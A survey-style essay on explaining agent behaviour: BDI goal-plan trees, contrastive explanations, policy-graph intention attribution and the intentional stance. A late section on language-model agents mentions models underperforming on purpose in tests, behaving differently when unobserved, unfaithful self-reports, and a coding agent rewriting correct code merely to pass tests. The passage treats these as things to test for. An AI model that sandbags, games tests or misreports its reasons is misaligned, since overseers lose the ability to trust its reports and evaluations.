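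In *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior*, a manual for classifying the explanations people give, Malle (2000) divides reasons into desires, beliefs and valuings. If Anne waters her plants because she wants them to thrive, her reason is a desire. Desires can be fulfilled and beliefs can be true or false, but neither applies to valuings, such as enjoying skiing or liking how a band plays. All reasons must be things the person was at least dimly aware of when deciding and regarded as reasonable grounds for acting.

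Some explanations of deliberate acts give no reason in this sense. Knobe and Malle describe a mother, Jessie, who punishes her son. She may have thought that he broke the window and that she should therefore punish him, but she certainly didn't decide to punish him because she thought she was a tyrant. If her tyrannical character played a part, it did so by shaping her reasons, which makes it part of what Malle calls the causal history of reasons. His scheme also includes enabling factors, such as skill or opportunity, which explain how someone managed to do what they intended.

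An account of the delivery robot could include all of these. Its reason for turning back was that it believed the lift was out of order. The causal history is that an engineer had programmed it to return undelivered medicine instead of waiting. An enabling factor is that its battery held enough charge to reach the pharmacy. BDI explanations normally give only reasons. That suits a nurse, but an engineer who wants to know why the robot has the rule about returning medicine won't find out from its beliefs and goals.

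Belief-desire-intention explanations rarely cite an intention by itself. Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer point out in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior* that "she did x because she intended to do x" is useless, whereas the beliefs and goals behind the intention do explain the action.

"Because the lift was out of order" and "because I believed the lift was out of order" give the same reason, and Malle and colleagues treat them as two ways of expressing one hypothesis about the action. If the data feed is stale, however, the shorter version may be wrong about the lift, so the longer one is less likely to make a nurse overconfident.

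### The coffee agent's goal-plan tree

In *Why Bad Coffee?* (2021), Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues turned Malle's three types of reason into an algorithm. They cite evidence that people use the same concepts to explain what robots do. BDI software already has beliefs and desires, so they added the third type, valuings. Their example is Jo, an academic who needs coffee while visiting a colleague, Ann.

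The algorithm works on a goal-plan tree, a diagram of an agent's goals, the alternative ways to reach each, and the actions these consist of. The goal of getting coffee is at the top. Below it are three options, each with a condition that has to hold before the agent can choose it:

| Option | Condition | Steps, in order | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen coffee | A staff card is available | Get a staff card, go to the kitchen, get coffee | Bad | None |
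| Office coffee | Ann is in her office | Go to the office, get a pod, get coffee | Good | None |
| Shop coffee | The agent has money | Go to the shop, pay, get coffee | Very good | High |

To get a staff card, the agent can use its own if it has one, or a colleague's if the colleague is available. Each goal in the tree is either a choice or a sequence. For a choice, such as how to get coffee or how to get a card, the agent picks one of the branches below. For a sequence, such as getting kitchen coffee, it carries out all of them in order. Actions are at the ends of the branches. Each action can have a precondition, which must be true before the agent can perform it, and a postcondition, which the action makes true. For instance, paying at the shop requires money, and going to the shop results in the agent being there.

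### Six factors behind one action

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the same tree. Suppose the agent got its own card, went to the kitchen and got coffee. It had money, and a colleague's card was available, but Ann wasn't in her office. If someone asks, "Why did you get your own staff card?", the algorithm finds the answer by working up the tree from that action.

1. **Desires.** List the goals above the action, but leave out the choices, because the branch the agent took is more informative than the choice itself. Above the action are getting a staff card (a choice), getting kitchen coffee (a sequence) and getting coffee (a choice). Only one desire remains, to get kitchen coffee.
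2. **Beliefs that made the action possible.** Collect the preconditions of the action and of everything the agent did before it, and the conditions on the branches that lead down to it. This gives two beliefs: the agent has its own card, and a staff card is available.
3. **Beliefs that excluded alternatives.** At each choice above the action, find the options whose conditions failed. Ann wasn't in her office, so office coffee was impossible.
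4. **Valuings.** At each choice, find the options that were open but not taken, and record that the agent preferred what it did. It preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

In English, the answer with all six factors would be roughly: "I wanted kitchen coffee, I had my own card, a staff card was available, Ann wasn't in her office, I would rather use my own card than a colleague's, and I would rather have kitchen coffee than shop coffee."

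The second step needs a filter to keep trivial items off the list. For example, being at the shop is a precondition for getting coffee there, but the algorithm leaves it out because the agent met it by going to the shop.

The last two steps depend on the type of choice. If a program tries its options in a fixed order, the algorithm reports only the failed conditions of earlier options, and no valuings. If the options are mutually exclusive, it reports neither failed conditions nor valuings, because the condition that held already implies that the others failed.

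The 2021 version also reports failures and preparations. If Jo walks to Ann's office and finds she has just left for a meeting, his explanation for going to the shop includes the failed attempt to get pod coffee. If someone asks why he paid at the shop, his explanation includes the fact that he had to pay to get the coffee.

That version can also explain why the agent prefers an option, because each option is labelled with its quality, cost and distance. If quality matters most, the explanation for choosing the shop is that its coffee is the best. If another factor outweighs quality, the program can explain that the agent chose the kitchen, despite its poorer coffee, because it was cheaper and closer.

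### Asking "why this and not that?"

Someone who asks only about a card may not want all six factors. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf observe that people don't want to hear every belief, goal and rejected action that a system tracked. Winikoff's 2026 paper therefore lets the person asking name the foil, the action they had in mind instead, and uses it to filter the six factors.

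If the reader asks why the agent got its own card instead of a colleague's, the program finds the lowest point in the tree above both actions, which is the choice of staff card. The goals and conditions above that point would have been the same whichever card the agent took, so they can't explain the difference. The program drops them, along with any choices made higher up.

It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions. Winikoff justifies this with Grice's maxims of conversation, by which someone who asks about a particular action implies that it was the first one they didn't expect. Two of the six factors remain, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred this card to a colleague's.

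The saving depends on where the foil is in the tree. The last column below applies the same rules to the question "Why did the agent get its own card instead of going to the shop?"

| Factor | Foil: a colleague's card | Foil: going to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Desire for kitchen coffee | Dropped | Kept |
| Belief that it has its own card | Kept | Kept |
| Belief that a staff card is available | Dropped | Kept |
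| Belief that Ann isn't in her office | Dropped | Kept |
| Preference for its own card over a colleague's | Kept | Kept |
| Preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee | Dropped | Kept |

With the shop as the foil, the filter removes nothing, because the two actions share only the top goal, which the full explanation had already left out. The explanation therefore keeps Ann's absence and the choice between two cards, though neither affects whether the kitchen is better than the shop. The filter removes factors above the point where the two courses of action separate, but it doesn't check whether each factor below that point is relevant.

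A reader who asks only "why?" may have a foil in mind without naming it, so the program works out the answer for every valid foil and keeps any factor that appears in at least one answer. For the staff card, the shop is a valid foil, so the reader gets all six factors again.

A foil is valid if the agent didn't do it and if, at some choice the agent made, the foil could have been the first step of another option and the actual action could have been the first step of the option taken. By this rule, going to the kitchen has no valid foil, because the agent had already settled on the kitchen when it fetched its card. But a person who first notices the agent in the corridor might well ask why it is going to the kitchen instead of the shop. A usable system would have to recognise that the question is about an earlier decision.

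### The test on 1,000 trees

A contrastive explanation can't be longer than the full one, since it is filtered from it. To find out how much shorter it tends to be, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees. Each had at least 20 nodes (goals and actions), up to five levels, and between two and five branches below each goal. He based these settings on an existing 22-node tree for making pancakes. For every action in every tree, he generated a sequence of actions that included it, and compared the full explanation with the contrastive one for each valid foil.

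When the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median size of the contrastive explanation stayed roughly constant, however long the full one was. Contrastive explanations were also substantially smaller than full ones for two trees from a BDI software competition, one for controlling a lift and one for logistics. Much of the length of long explanations probably comes from the preconditions of earlier actions and from choices high in the tree, which the filter is designed to remove.

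The result supports the method for large agents, where a full explanation would be unreadable, but it covers only length. The conditions in the random trees were arbitrary labels, so the test couldn't show whether people would understand the explanations. Every valid foil also counted equally, whereas real readers will ask about some far more often than others. If they mostly ask about large decisions, such as kitchen or shop, their explanations will be shortened by less than the median suggests. The comparison also assumed that the program knew the foil, so it doesn't show how long the answers to a plain "why?" would be.

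### Fixed patterns

An earlier approach keeps explanations short by always selecting the same few items. Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2010) worked on virtual characters for training exercises, where trainees learn more if they understand why the characters act as they do. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* describes how an algorithm selects beliefs and goals from the agent's log when someone asks for an explanation.

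One such pattern gives the goal and the beliefs that enabled the action. Winikoff and colleagues illustrate it with "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room". For the staff card, it would produce something like "I wanted a staff card; I had my own".

This is short and easy to program, and it won't get much longer as the tree grows. But it leaves out the alternatives, so a reader can't learn from it why the agent didn't borrow a colleague's card. One pattern also doesn't suit every action, so Harbers and colleagues let designers specify different selection algorithms within the same model, and compared four of them in a small study with trainees.

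### When to explain without being asked

The methods above produce an explanation only after someone asks a question. Wang and colleagues, who found that people want explanations for surprises, propose a way for a robot to explain itself without being asked. In their example, a person tells the robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher. The robot is close to the table with the cups, but it goes to the dishwasher first.

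Their first algorithm decides whether an action is surprising. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions that a person would expect to follow it. For example, someone who sees a robot open a door expects it to go through. If the next action in a plan isn't on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list, so the same pair of actions won't trigger an explanation again. A robot that starts with empty lists explains everything once, so designers can fill in obvious pairs beforehand. They can also keep separate lists for different people, since the person who asked the robot to clean the kitchen knows why it is heading there, but a flatmate may not.

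A second algorithm decides what to include:

1. Collect the conditions under which the robot adopted its current plan and the larger plans it belongs to.
2. Starting from the surprising action, go forward through the plan until an action changes one of those conditions.
3. Report the conditions and the actions up to that point.

For the dishwasher, the condition is that the door is closed, and opening the door changes it. The explanation would be roughly "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going over to open it." If no later action changes any of the conditions, the algorithm reports the entire rest of the plan, which could be long.

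Two details are worth checking before implementing these algorithms. The formula for collecting conditions covers the larger plans but omits the current plan's own condition, although the accompanying description includes it. The closed door might be one of these omitted conditions. The surprise check compares neighbouring actions within one plan, so it would miss a surprise in the plan's first action.

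A list of expected pairs is also a crude model of surprise because it leaves out the circumstances. After the robot has explained one trip to the dishwasher, it will make the same trip without explanation next time, even if it has a different reason.

A foil would improve the explanation in this example. The person expected the robot to fetch the cups first, and a closed door doesn't quite explain why it didn't. A full explanation would include the fact that the robot can't open the door while holding cups. The first algorithm has a list of what the person expected, which would supply foils for a contrastive explanation, but the second algorithm doesn't use it. Wang and colleagues built a working prototype in Jason, a platform for BDI programs, but did not test its explanations on users.

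### Choosing what to say

None of these methods determines how many factors an explanation should include. Winikoff and Sidorenko, in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, report evidence that single-factor explanations are too short. Six factors are too many if four are irrelevant to the question. To stop after three factors, a program would have to rank them first, but the tree contains no measure of which ones the reader doesn't already know. Removing repetition seems safer than cutting the list at a fixed number. In the coffee example, the belief that the agent has its own card makes it almost redundant to add that a staff card is available.

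Whether to state the goal depends on whether the reader already knows it. The fixed pattern always includes it. The contrastive filter drops any goal that both actions would have served, because a shared goal can't explain the choice between them. But a reader can name a sensible foil without knowing the goal. Suppose a nurse asks why the delivery robot took the medicine back to the pharmacy instead of the storeroom, when both have refrigerators. The filter would drop the goal of keeping the medicine cold, although she might need to know it to decide what to do when the robot is late again. A designer could restore the goal for readers who didn't set the task.

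The choice of foil affects the answer most, and the program can easily choose the wrong one. In one of Winikoff's examples, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The foil was flipping it by throwing it in the air, so the contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula." A reader who wondered why the robot was flipping the pancake at all would have wanted to know that the first side was done, but the filter had removed that information. Readers in his experiment preferred the full explanation in this case, and he suspects the foil was the reason. He recommends letting users specify the foil.

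Sometimes readers can't do that, because they don't know which decision surprised them. *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021) describes a dialogue in which the person and the agent compare their versions of events step by step, covering beliefs, plans and outside events, until they find a difference or establish that there is none. With the delivery robot, a nurse might discover that she and the robot agreed about the lift but not about whether the medicine could wait. This takes longer than reading a sentence on a screen, so it is better suited to finding faults than to use in a busy corridor.

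### When the explanation is reliable by construction

An explanation taken from a goal-plan tree is reliable only if the tree determines what the agent does. If it does, the explanation seems to avoid the problems of a language model's account of itself, because the program looks up what the agent believed and which options it had instead of guessing. The program also returns the same factors every time it is given the same tree and the same record.

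In a BDI program, an explanation built from the tree can reflect how the software decides, because the tree's conditions are the ones the software checks before it adopts a plan. *Ex-Plan* (Davies and Esfandiari, 2026) stays close to the running program by reconstructing decisions from the triggers and conditions of the program's plans and a record of what it executed. A tree drawn afterwards to describe a system that works in another way offers no such guarantee, even though it can produce the same six factors in the same words. An agent without an accessible tree calls for other methods.

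Even an accurate tree contains nothing more detailed than the agent's actions. If going to the kitchen is a single action that a trained navigation system carries out, the tree can explain why the agent went there but not why it took the long way round.

Valuings need particular care because the algorithm infers them from the agent's choice. It assumes that if an option was open and the agent didn't take it, the agent preferred something else. But software may take the first option on a list whose condition holds, or pick one at random. "I would rather have kitchen coffee than shop coffee" would then be false, even if the rest of the tree were accurate. The version with fixed-order choices avoids this error if the designer labels the choice correctly. Notes on quality, cost and distance help only if the agent uses them to choose.

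The record must also include what the agent believed when it made the decision. If Ann returns to her office while the agent is in the kitchen, a program that explains the decision using the agent's current beliefs will miss that she was out. It may even conclude that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to hers.

A tester can check the tree like any other explanation, by changing the conditions it cites. If the agent loses its own card and everything else stays the same, including its preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee, the tree predicts that it will borrow a colleague's card. If the agent still tries to use its own card, its belief that it had one didn't cause the action.

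The last step, turning the factors into English, can introduce errors. Winikoff and colleagues wrote an algorithm for this step. In one of their examples, quality and price matter equally and distance matters less. The resulting sentence justifies the choice of shop by its better quality and distance but omits its high price. Everything in the sentence may be true, but the reader doesn't learn that one of the two most important considerations counted against the choice.

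For his 2026 experiment, Winikoff used software to select the factors, then put them into English himself. In one scenario, a drone accepts a request to deliver supplies to a rescue worker, but the full explanation includes "I have a task to guide the first responder". That is the wrong task, and a reader can't tell whether the mistake was already in the tree or Winikoff introduced it when he wrote the English.

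The names of the goals also matter. *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* (Broekens, Harbers and colleagues) notes that deriving explanations directly from the agent's reasoning has the advantage of requiring only the agent model, but questions the quality of the results. A goal named "getKitchenCoffee" is much easier to translate into an explanation than one named "mode3", whose meaning the translator would have to guess.

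A tester can check the wording by giving the finished sentence to someone who hasn't seen the factors and asking them to list the beliefs, desires and preferences it contains. Comparing their list with the original factors shows which ones were lost in the writing and which were made up. This check is more important when a language model writes the sentence, because it can easily write a fluent one that includes a plausible reason that was never in the tree.

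A correct two-factor answer omits some causes on purpose. It can be a complete answer to "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?" But as an answer to "Why did you get your own card?", it would fail the demanding definition of faithfulness that Barez and colleagues use, because it leaves out the desire for kitchen coffee and Ann's absence. A tester therefore needs to record the question, including the foil, with the explanation.

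## Attributing intentions to an agent whose workings are hidden

A goal-plan tree is available only when someone has designed the agent around goals. Many agents instead learn from data or by trial and error, and their weights have no labels such as "get kitchen coffee". An observer can attribute intentions to such an agent only from its behaviour. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues have a method for calculating how well an attributed intention fits that behaviour.

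### From observed behaviour to a graph

The method treats the agent as having a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The observer can't see the rule and estimates it by counting:

1. Watch the agent many times, and record each situation, the action it took and what happened next.
2. Describe every situation with a short list of statements, such as "carrying medicine" or "at the lift". Situations with the same description count as one state.
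3. Count how often the agent took action a in state s, which estimates P(a | s), and how often that action led to state s′, which estimates P(s′ | a, s). Also count how much of its time the agent spent in each state, P(s).
4. Draw the states as points, joined by arrows that carry these probabilities. This is the policy graph.
5. Propose a desire. It consists of a set of states and an action that would fulfil it there, for example handing over the medicine while at the ward.
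6. For each state, calculate the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire. This is the state's intention value.

The calculation adds up the probabilities of all the routes that end in fulfilment:

I_d(s) = Σ P(route) × P(a_d | last state of the route)

Here d is the desire, a_d is the action that fulfils it, and each route runs from s to a state where taking a_d would fulfil d. A program works backwards from the states where the agent can fulfil the desire.

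Suppose the delivery robot always hands over the medicine once it reaches the ward, so the ward has an intention value of 1. From the lift, the robot reaches the ward 75% of the time and otherwise turns back, which ends the trip, so the lift's value is 0.75. From the corridor, it heads for the lift 80% of the time and otherwise turns back, so the corridor's value is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

The program can also use these values to answer "why?" questions. Heading for the lift takes the robot from a state with a value of 0.6 to one with a value of 0.75, so the program can explain that the robot did it to deliver the medicine. If an action lowers the expected value but has some chance of raising the value, the program can explain it as a gamble, like buying a lottery ticket. If neither explanation fits any proposed desire, the method treats the action as unintentional.

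The formula has no deadline. If a game never ended and an agent could not get permanently stuck, pressing buttons at random would almost certainly lead it to serve a bowl of soup eventually, so its intention value would be close to 1 everywhere. In practice, the program drops any contribution below a cut-off, usually 0.0001, so that it can finish. This also removes long, improbable routes, so the values depend partly on the cut-off.

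They depend much more on the descriptions chosen in the second step. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues illustrate this in their 2024 paper with an agent at a traffic light that always goes up on green and never on yellow or red. Suppose the light is yellow 50% of the time and green 5%. If the description doesn't distinguish yellow from green, the agent appears to go up only 9% of the time when the light is either color (5 of every 55 moments), so its most consistent behavior looks occasional.

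### How much the attribution covers, and how often it comes true

A very low intention value, such as 0.03, is a poor reason to attribute an intention to an agent, so the person who wants the explanation sets a commitment threshold, C, and attributes the intention only in states where the value is at least C. The attributed intention probability is the share of time the agent spends in those states. The expected intention is the average intention value in those states, weighted by the time the agent spends in each. It estimates how often the agent fulfils the intentions attributed to it.

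For example, an agent with three states might spend 20% of its time in the first, 30% in the second and 50% in the third. The states' intention values might be 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, respectively.

| Threshold | States with an attributed intention | Attributed intention probability | Expected intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | All three | 1.0 | 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.46 |
| 0.5 | First and second | 0.5 | (0.18 + 0.18) / 0.5 = 0.72 |
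| 0.8 | First only | 0.2 | 0.18 / 0.2 = 0.9 |

With the lowest threshold, the observer can always name an intention, but the agent will fulfil it less than half the time. With the highest, the agent nearly always fulfils the intention, but the observer cannot explain 80% of the agent's behaviour.

The expected intention is never below the threshold, because it averages only values at or above that threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a result of 0.72 is about midway between the lowest and highest possible results. The result is calculated from the graph rather than counted from new runs. A tester can check the calibration of the intention values on separate runs set aside for testing.

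Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure interpretability by the attributed intention probability and reliability by the expected intention. They use "interpretability" and "reliability" differently from other work on this subject. The attributed intention probability measures coverage, which doesn't show that a reader understands the explanation. The expected intention measures fulfilment, which shows that the named result tends to follow but not that the agent acted because of it.

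Coverage also grows as people propose more desires. Reliability can fall as a result, although Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues expect it to stay the same and see no drawback in adding desires. In the example with a threshold of 0.5, suppose someone proposes a second desire with a value of 0.55 in the third state and lower values elsewhere. The observer can now always name an intention, but the expected intention falls from 0.72 to 0.635.

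### Cooks in a small kitchen

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked, a video game in which two agents make onion soup together. An agent puts three onions in a pot, waits for the soup to cook, scoops it into a dish and delivers it to a serving area. Most of the agents learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward), and the game rewards only delivery. The researchers built each graph from 1,500 games of up to 400 steps. They proposed three kinds of desire: to put the first onion in a pot, to add further onions and to serve the soup.

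The best result in the 2024 paper, with a threshold of 0.5, came from an agent that had an attributed intention 77% of the time and fulfilled it 91% of the time. Its partner had no attributed intention. The partner was on the other side of a counter and couldn't reach the pot or the serving area, so it could never fulfil any of the proposed desires, although it helped by passing onions across. An agent without an attributed intention may therefore have a goal that nobody thought of.

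In a more cramped kitchen, agents that specialised in serving had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time, because they appeared idle for most of the game. An agent that chose its actions at random also had a high expected intention, but only in states that made up less than 0.1% of its time. A tester who reported only the expected intention would have credited this random agent with reliable intentions.

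A small change in the threshold can determine whether the program attributes an intention to an agent. In what Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call State 11, an agent holds a dish in front of a pot of finished soup. Its intention value for serving is 0.505, barely above the threshold, and the program would have named no intention if the threshold had been 0.51. Instead, it reports that the agent intends to serve and that using the pot furthers this by an expected 0.08. When asked how the agent will serve, it gives a plan: scoop up the soup, move right, turn to the serving area and deliver.

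The researchers investigated why the value was so low. The partner, which imitates human players, was near the dishes and often picked one up. It would stop cooking when it had a dish but no soup, so the first agent often left the serving to the partner. This explanation is plausible, but letting the partner serve was not one of the proposed desires. The researchers reached it by reading and interpreting the graph themselves, as people did before there was a method.

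The graph was more useful for locating behaviour that needed investigation. In one game, the values stayed low for about 80 steps, and the researchers found that the agent was stuck because its partner hadn't passed it a dish. Later in the same game, the agent reached a situation it hadn't encountered while they were building the graph. It was holding soup next to the serving area but kept turning round and interacting with an onion on the counter.

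### A car that braked

*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to 830 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each. It describes each half-second with eleven features, such as speed, steering and whether a pedestrian was ahead. It proposes safe desires, such as stopping for pedestrians at a crossing, and unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign.

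With a threshold of 0.5, at least one intention could be attributed 75.7% of the time, with an expected intention of 92.0%. For unsafe desires alone, the figures were 6.2% and 85.9%. Most of the coverage comes from a single desire, to keep in lane. A car fulfils this desire by going straight, accelerating or braking while it moves forward in its lane, so a car already doing so will almost always fulfil it. High figures for such a desire therefore do little to explain why the car acted as it did.

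The unsafe desires have a similar problem. A car fulfils the desire to ignore a stop sign if it is moving near one and does anything except brake or stop. A car that rolls on for half a second and then brakes has therefore fulfilled both the desire to ignore the sign and the desire to stop for it. The 3.2% of the time in which cars "intended" to ignore a stop sign may include a good deal of ordinary driving. (The data also lack the colour of traffic lights, so some cars that apparently failed to stop for a light probably had a green one.)

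In one scene, the car was changing lanes and braked almost to a halt when another vehicle cut in without signalling. Most people would say it braked to avoid a crash. But collision avoidance wasn't among the proposed desires, so the program gave the car's intention as moving into the lane on its right, with a value of 0.589. It explained the braking as a step towards a lane change to the left, because braking had a 20% chance of raising that value by 0.008. Montese and colleagues recognise that a missing desire is the likely reason and suggest adding collision avoidance.

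Adding a desire would probably repair the explanation of this scene. But if people add one whenever an explanation looks wrong, they will get explanations that agree with what they already thought. A fairer test would settle the list of desires first, then apply it to scenes that nobody had used to choose them.

### Acting for the sake of a result

Even a well-chosen desire with a high intention value may not be the agent's goal. Suppose the delivery robot passes a noticeboard on every trip to the ward. A desire to pass the noticeboard would score at least as high as the desire to deliver medicine, and the graph contains nothing to distinguish a goal from a side effect. A person would immediately reject the noticeboard as the goal because they know what hospitals use delivery robots for.

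Whether this matters depends on what an intention is. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) defines it as the part of an agent's mental state that commits it to fulfilling its desires, and calls an agent explicable if a human user understands that intention correctly. By this definition, an attribution can be wrong even if it predicts everything the agent does. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that their attributions may not be strictly right, but defend them as useful. In *The structure of intentional action*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026) set a stricter standard based on models from neuroscience. The five hallmarks of intentional action they propose are conflict level, cognitive control, memory, endogeny (roughly, whether the action originates in the agent) and the complexity of the action's pattern, and don't include how often the agent reaches a result.

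A high intention value can mean that the agent strongly favours a result, or just that the result is easy to reach. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, proposes separating desirability from feasibility by also calculating the potential intention, which is the highest value the agent could attain if it chose every action to fulfil the desire.

Two robots can have the same intention value of 0.6 for delivering medicine for different reasons. The first always heads for the lift, but the lift works only 60% of the time. This robot's potential intention is also 0.6, so it is already doing all it can. The second robot's lift always works, but the robot heads for it on only 60% of trips and otherwise goes to its charger. Its potential intention is 1.0, and the gap of 0.4 suggests that it has other priorities, which the intention value alone does not show.

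The comparison would also show that the random agent in Overcooked isn't trying to serve the soup, wherever better choices would have got it served more often. It wouldn't rule out an intention to pass the noticeboard, since a robot doing everything it can to reach the ward is also doing everything it can to pass the noticeboard on the way. Montese describes potential intention as ongoing work and gives no results for it yet.

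To tell a goal from a side effect, the tester has to change the situation so that pursuing the goal no longer produces the side effect, for instance by moving the noticeboard to another corridor. If the robot still goes to the ward, the noticeboard wasn't its goal. A policy graph can't replace this experiment, because it contains only what the agent did in situations it encountered. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that the graph can't support conclusions about actions the agent never took, and suggest sending an agent to explore those actions where the tester has access to the environment.

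A failed experiment of this kind can be hard to interpret. If someone moved the serving area in Overcooked and the agent walked to the old place, the agent might have no goal of serving soup, or it might have that goal but be unable to cope with a new kitchen. The researchers trained their agents from scratch for each kitchen, so the second possibility is serious.

### The ladder of intentions

A single desire is often too simple an explanation. The car in the braking scene was changing lanes while staying safe, and it gave up the lane change when it could no longer do both. *Ladder of intentions* (Montese, 2025) places this kind of question in a framework intended to cover agents of different designs. The framework divides an agent into levels, from the designer's intentions at the top to the executed action at the bottom, with each level causing the one below.

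For the delivery robot, a question at the lowest level is why it turned round, given its plan. A question at the next level is why it was following a plan to return the medicine, given what it wants. Above that, one could ask why keeping the medicine cold took priority over delivering it quickly. Montese notes that most methods for explaining agents work at the level of the action, while policy graphs can also answer questions at the level of the plan. Her current work is on priorities. A record of behaviour doesn't show the designer's intentions, so one has to ask the designer about those.

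### Whether to speak of beliefs and desires at all

People readily attribute intentions, even to geometric shapes moving in a film, as the psychologists Heider and Simmel found in a 1944 experiment. Critics of anthropomorphism therefore have good reason to suspect that an explanation in terms of desires reflects the observer's habits more than the machine. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues share this concern, so they make each attribution testable against thousands of observations. This protects an observer from generalising from one striking episode, but the vocabulary may still be wrong, because the proposed desires come from people imagining what they would want in the agent's place.

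Dennett offers a way to talk about a machine's beliefs, desires and intentions without claiming that it has a mind. He distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics, and the design stance uses knowledge of what the parts are for. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it should do, given its beliefs and desires. In his favourite example, a chess computer, nobody could predict the next move by following the electrons, and reading the code would take far too long, but a good player who assumes that the computer wants to win can narrow 20 or 30 legal moves down to about four.

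Dennett considers the intentional stance justified when it helps predict behavior. It hardly helps with a thermostat, since "it wants the room at 22 degrees" predicts nothing we couldn't predict from the design. The same test applies to a trained agent. A policy graph already predicts the agent's next action from past frequencies, so attributing a desire is justified only if it makes the prediction easier for a person or works in situations where the frequencies don't apply.

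Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, extends this defence to neural networks that make decisions about people. He argues that belief-desire explanations are often enough for judging whether a decision was justified, provided they are brief and let us accurately predict what the system will do. We accept such explanations from judges and councils without examining their brains, and he sees no general reason to demand more of a machine in the same role. He uses "belief" by analogy, to mean whatever has the same role in predicting the machine as a belief has in predicting a person.

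Zerilli's main example is a network that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. Its beliefs include the facts about the prisoner and the generalisations it learned in training, perhaps that people over 21 whose offence scores above 8 for seriousness are high-risk. Anyone who knows this rule can predict that an 18-year-old whose offence scores 7 will count as low-risk. If the network also believed that Hispanic heritage was linked with criminality, knowing that would be enough to challenge the decision in law. The network's desire adds less to the explanation. Zerilli concedes that its goal comes close to "doing what it does", though he thinks that knowing its function still helps people predict it.

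Zerilli's argument is weakest in the step from prediction to explanation. He cites Dressel and Farid's research on a risk tool that uses 137 variables, whose scores people could predict from little more than age and the number of previous convictions. He takes this as evidence that a short list of beliefs can be enough. But the research also shows that a short list can predict the results of a system that computes them in another way. Suppose a tool relied on a prisoner's neighbourhood, which correlated with previous convictions. The explanation "it believes that people with many convictions reoffend" would predict most scores correctly, but a prisoner who relied on it would appeal on the wrong grounds.

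Zerilli allows explanations to be highly idealised as long as they track behaviour. This standard is defensible for a quick check on whether a decision was reasonable, but it does not meet Barez and colleagues' demanding standard of reliability, and an engineer who has to repair the system needs to know the actual cause. The charge of anthropomorphism is therefore strongest when someone moves from "it behaves as if it wanted this" to "it did it because it wanted this" without running the experiment that would distinguish the two claims.

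### Agents built on language models

Zerilli's argument assumes good faith. He considers the networks he discusses "not sophisticated enough to harbour deceptive motivations". We can't take that for granted with current language models such as GPT-6 Astra, which could underperform on purpose in OpenAI's tests. An intention attributed to an agent from its behaviour under observation may not guide its behaviour when it has reason to think nobody is watching.

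Policy graphs are also harder to build for these agents, which act by writing text and calling other software. The method assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state, but a language model's next action can depend on anything in the conversation so far. The tester can add parts of that history to the state description, but each added yes-or-no statement doubles the number of possible states. Ten statements allow 1,024 states, and fifteen allow 32,768. The 1,500 games in the Overcooked study contain at most 600,000 steps, which would provide about 586 observations per state with ten statements but only 18 with fifteen if they were spread evenly.

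Unlike the Overcooked agents, a language model can also generate statements about its intentions. Observers can compare these with its behaviour, though planted-hint tests have shown that such statements often leave out what influenced the model. Montese doubts that explanations in terms of purpose can be as reliable for agents with language-model components, because these models learn to predict the next word rather than what words mean. (This describes only part of their training, since developers also train them with rewards.) She leaves open whether reliable explanations are always possible.

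A tester can still check a particular attribution. Suppose a programming agent changes code until all the automatic tests pass, and explains that it wanted to fix the bug. It might instead have wanted the tests to pass. Both desires normally lead to the same actions, so the tester adds a test that requires a wrong result. If the agent reports the faulty test, this supports its explanation. If it rewrites correct code to produce the wrong result, it may have wanted only to pass, or it may have wanted correct code and believed that the test was right. To distinguish these, the tester runs the task again and tells the agent that the test is faulty. If the agent still rewrites the code, the desire to pass becomes the better explanation, unless the agent missed or distrusted the message. Repeating both versions many times with different wording would show whether the result depends on one prompt.

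Another option is to put the language model inside a BDI program. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review of agent designs, describes hybrid systems in which explicit BDI control selects what to do and verifies that it happens. The program's record then shows which intention the agent committed to, but if the language model proposed the plan, the record doesn't show why it proposed that one.

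## What user studies of BDI explanations found

Researchers have tested which parts of a BDI explanation people want, mostly with written scenarios or short videos. In the five most recent experiments, people rated or ranked explanations but didn't have to predict what the agent would do next, so the results are better evidence of what people like than of what they understand.

### Goals or beliefs

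The earliest studies compared short explanations. In 2010, Harbers and colleagues tested theirs on virtual characters for training exercises, and Broekens and colleagues used an agent that makes pancakes, asking people how natural its explanations sounded and how useful they would be for learning to cook. In 2017, Kaptein and colleagues found that adults had a stronger preference than children for explanations that give a goal. As Winikoff notes, the results of all three studies sometimes depended on the scenario, so they don't support a general rule about whether a robot should give its goal or its belief.

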